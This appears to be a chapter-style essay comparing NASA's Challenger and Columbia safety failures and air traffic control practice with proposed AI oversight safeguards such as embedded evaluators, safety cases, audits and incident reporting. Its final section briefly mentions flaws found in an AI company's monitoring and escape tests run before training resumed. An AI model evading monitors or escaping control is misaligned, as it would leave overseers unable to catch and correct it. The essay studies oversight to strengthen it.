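At the end of both the Challenger teleconference and the meeting about Columbia's wing, someone asked whether anyone had anything to add, and the worried engineers said nothing. Vaughan (2024) reports in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* that Thiokol's engineers did not know during the Challenger teleconference that many people at the other two sites supported them and were preparing to cancel the launch. The sites were connected only by telephone, so people could not see the faces of those at the other sites.

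Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies record safety objections, answer them in writing, and pass them to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship. This could reduce structural secrecy, because senior officials would read an objection in the objector's own words rather than in a manager's summary. If every participant on 27 January had written down a view, Thiokol's engineers could have learned that others agreed with them. Aldrich, who had to be satisfied that the shuttle was ready, could also have found out about the dispute.

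Nearly all the evidence for requiring replies to written warnings comes from cases where the requirement was missing, and the record also shows how this safeguard could fail. Boisjoly and Ebeling put their warnings in writing in 1985. Thiokol responded to Boisjoly's fears with a task force that its own members thought was too small, and kept shipping motors. A required reply helps only if the person who writes it, or someone who will read it, can stop the work. It also doesn't help when nobody objects, and before Columbia's last flight there were few written warnings about foam to answer.

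### Helping people recognize near misses

Dillon and Tinsley's original experiments showed that people easily mistake a near miss for a success, and later research tested whether organizations could reduce this error. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies with business students and with NASA managers and contractors. Subtle messages about accountability, the project's significance, or avoiding risk made participants examine near misses more critically.

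Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers then worked with Madsen on *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, the study of anomaly reports from uncrewed NASA missions. A stronger safety climate and higher stakes were each associated with more reporting, and the two factors interacted. In follow-up laboratory experiments, both factors also made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success.

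The two kinds of evidence support each other, since the experiments can show cause and the mission records come from real work. But the studies measured whether people recognized and reported near misses, not whether anyone delayed a flight. A message that works when someone reads it minutes before judging a case may also lose its effect after five years on posters. Madsen told BYU News that leaders have to back up what they say, because employees are good at noticing what managers really value. Columbia launched in a period when NASA was reporting few near misses. NASA managers were also getting messages during that period, including a screensaver that counted down to a construction deadline.

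Reporting systems try to make it easier for people to report the problems they notice. CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), which drew partly on discussions with experts on US military reporting systems, favors anonymity, simple forms and freedom from blame. NASA has long run a system of this sort, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. But speakers at a National Academies workshop discussed "blind spots" that leave many types of near misses unreported. Normalization creates such a blind spot because people don't report what has come to seem normal.

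### What air traffic controllers do every day

After her work on Challenger, Vaughan studied US air traffic control, a large technical system that mostly got things right. Like NASA, it was chronically short of money, ran to a tight schedule, and could kill people if it failed. She observed and interviewed controllers at four facilities around Boston in 2000 and 2001, again after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2017.

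Air traffic controllers worked in teams of three to eight, close enough to overhear one another, and corrected small problems as they arose. They also argued often. A controller whose airspace was too full could answer "unable" when a neighbor tried to hand over a plane, and the neighbor then had to hold it and manage the resulting queue. People got annoyed and sometimes shouted, but refusing was part of the job. Thiokol, by contrast, had never recommended against a launch until the night before Challenger's last one. An engineer refusing for the first time, by telephone and with a shuttle on the pad, has a much harder task than a controller who refuses regularly.

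Controllers could also change the system around them. They had a union, and in the 1990s the Clinton administration gave them a legal right to help design and introduce new technology and working arrangements. Vaughan describes how this worked after the FAA moved controllers from Manchester, New Hampshire, into a new building with Boston's controllers in 2004. The control room was so large that people could no longer hear each other, and supervisors could not reach them quickly. The first two Manchester controllers to train on Boston's busier airspace failed. Controllers, managers and union representatives formed a working group that rebuilt the middle of the room, redivided the airspace, and let Manchester controllers choose whether to train for the harder sectors. The merged facility became a model for others.

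These habits also seem to work in emergencies. On 11 September 2001, controllers at more than 650 facilities landed 4,000 flights in two hours, a task nobody had faced before (Columbia News, *The Complex World of Air Traffic Controllers*, 2022).

It is unclear how much of this NASA could have copied. Airplanes are standardized, and a controller usually finds out within minutes whether a decision was good, while booster engineers were learning about an experimental vehicle from 24 flights. These differences are large enough that Vaughan's comparison can't show that open argument, rather than simpler technology, kept air traffic safe.

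Her controllers also improvised when national rules didn't suit their airspace. Train drivers did much the same when they reinterpreted signals to run faster, and Sedlar and colleagues' review counts that as normalized deviance. The difference may be that controllers improvise within earshot of people who will object. Danger can still become normal in the larger system. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people, and federal investigators found that the FAA already had data on many earlier close calls between helicopters and planes there.

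### Whether new rules become new rituals

If people normalize danger while following the rules, more rules may only give them more procedures to complete before making the same decision. Barkett and colleagues largely accept this objection and think new requirements are unlikely to be enough on their own.

NASA's history supports the objection. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organization at NASA and instead found people who "deferred to layered and cumbersome regulations rather than the fundamentals of safety". Even the adversarial Flight Readiness Reviews could backfire. Vaughan explains that engineers fixed any problem a review exposed before moving up to the next level, so each round of criticism left the original case for flying better supported. Reviews often ran long, but they rarely delayed a launch over a technical problem.

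Still, the objection applies to some rules more than others. A rule that requires another signature on the same analysis can easily become a ritual. An order to photograph the wing is harder to reduce to a ritual, because the photograph could show a hole even if everyone believes the foam did no damage. The same is true of a rule that gives the decision to a different person. A new rule is probably just paperwork unless it brings in evidence that people would not otherwise have, or moves a decision to someone with less to lose by stopping.

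Practice also helps. The Board recommended that the Mission Management Team train on simulated emergencies that are full of unknowns and require its members to work with people across NASA and its contractors. Drills give managers some experience of stopping or asking for help before they have to do it in a real emergency.

None of these safeguards removes the pressure that led people to relax the rules. The Board thought only top-level leadership was likely to correct NASA's culture, and it left enforcement to the White House and Congress, whose demands had helped create the schedule pressure.

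### The AI versions

AI companies and lawmakers have adopted or proposed relatives of most of these safeguards. They differ a great deal in who can enforce them.

| Safeguard | What it rests on | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | Promises by Anthropic and OpenAI | Only if the company gives them that power |
| Safety case before training continues | The company's own policy and judgment | Yes, if the company rejects its own case |
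| Independent audits | Illinois law | Only if release depends on the result |
| Incident reporting | California law since January 2026, New York law from January 2027 | No, because it comes after the event |

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access to its models and staff. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could greatly reduce structural secrecy. The flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring suggest what outsiders with good access can catch.

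But evaluators who work at a company's invitation need to be invited back, and METR admitted that this concern had influenced the editing of its Hugging Face report. Barkett and colleagues want outside evaluators who don't depend on the developer for access or funding and who can publish what they find. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of both the FAA and the airlines. The 2026 promises fall well short of that. An evaluator who can only advise is also in roughly the same position as Boisjoly, who had the access he needed but no authority to stop the launch.

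A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one before training continues would rightly put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, with its eight claims, already looks a lot like a safety case. But the company that writes the argument also decides whether to accept it. OpenAI relied on its own escape tests when it resumed training, and Amodei will judge Anthropic's progress in January. Both companies have shown that they will stop, but neither has given an outsider the authority to decide when it can start again.

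The audits under Illinois law have a firmer basis, because a company can't drop a legal duty when a competitor pulls ahead. Their value will depend on whether the auditor has to judge the company's evidence or only check that it followed its procedures. At NASA, an auditor who checked only procedures would have found the booster group's waivers signed and most of its reviews complete, and could have missed that the evidence didn't support the group's conclusion. The auditor's independence also matters, for the reasons GAO gave NASA in 2017.

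Of these safeguards, incident reporting is the least able to stop anything, but it could help people outside a company see a trend. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. It defines such incidents narrowly, mostly as events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, so many near misses fall outside it. It also relies on the company to recognize the incident first, which can take months, as the Medicare case may show. The aviation system that Barkett and colleagues recommend as a model lets individual pilots and controllers report near misses without blame. An equivalent for AI would have to accept a report from the engineer who saw the message board in May, however the company later classified the event.
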